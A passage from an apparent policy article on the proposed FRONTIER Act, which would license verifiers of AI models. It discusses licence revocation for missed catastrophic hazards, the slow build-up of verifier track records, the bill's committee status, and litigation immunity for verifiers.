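- Models it had verified failed to reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

The last of these would punish a missed hazard even if the verifier's clients did not care about it. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended adequate fixes, and that the failure happened because the developer had not made them. This would help divide the blame between verifier and developer. It would also encourage defensive reports, since a verifier that recommended every fix it could think of would be more likely to have an excuse later.

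A verifier that worked carefully but still missed a hazard could lose its licence under the same rule. That risk might drive good organisations out of the market, or make the official reluctant to revoke a licence when there were few replacements. The standard is also hard to apply, because the bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Unless there is a disaster, people could argue for years about whether a model's benefits outweigh that risk.

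With five developers and two reports a year from each, the market might produce only ten reports a year. Even if one verifier wrote them all, it would need more than 19 years to reach the 194 clean approvals that the insurer needed when every disaster counted against the evaluator. Inspecting verifiers' work would therefore reveal much more about their quality than waiting for their records to build up.

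Representatives from both parties introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It has not become law. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

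### What lawsuits can reveal

A lawsuit can expose an error that no regulator has investigated. The legal scholar Roy Shapira argued in *Law and Reputation* (2020) that litigation affects companies' reputations by producing information about how they behaved. If an evaluator were sued, clients could learn from internal documents and sworn testimony whether it had been careless.

The FRONTIER Act would block access to most of that information. Licensed verifiers would be immune from claims over catastrophic harm unless a victim could show, by clear and convincing evidence, that wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. A victim also could not demand documents until the verifier had had a chance to seek dismissal of the case and the court had ruled on any such request. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, does not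 mention the immunity.

There is a reasonable case for some protection from lawsuits. An evaluator with a small budget could not pay for a disaster that killed hundreds of people, and the threat of being sued for one might stop it from taking the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest a narrower protection that would cover only evaluators who followed established good practice. A victim could still sue over careless work, and the court would have to examine how the evaluator ran its tests.

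Courts are slow, however, as the eleven-year dispute over TÜV Rheinland's part in the breast implant scandal showed. The parties may also settle before a judge decides who was at fault and agree to keep the documents secret. And a lawsuit usually needs a victim who knows about the harm, so it cannot expose a latent hazard.
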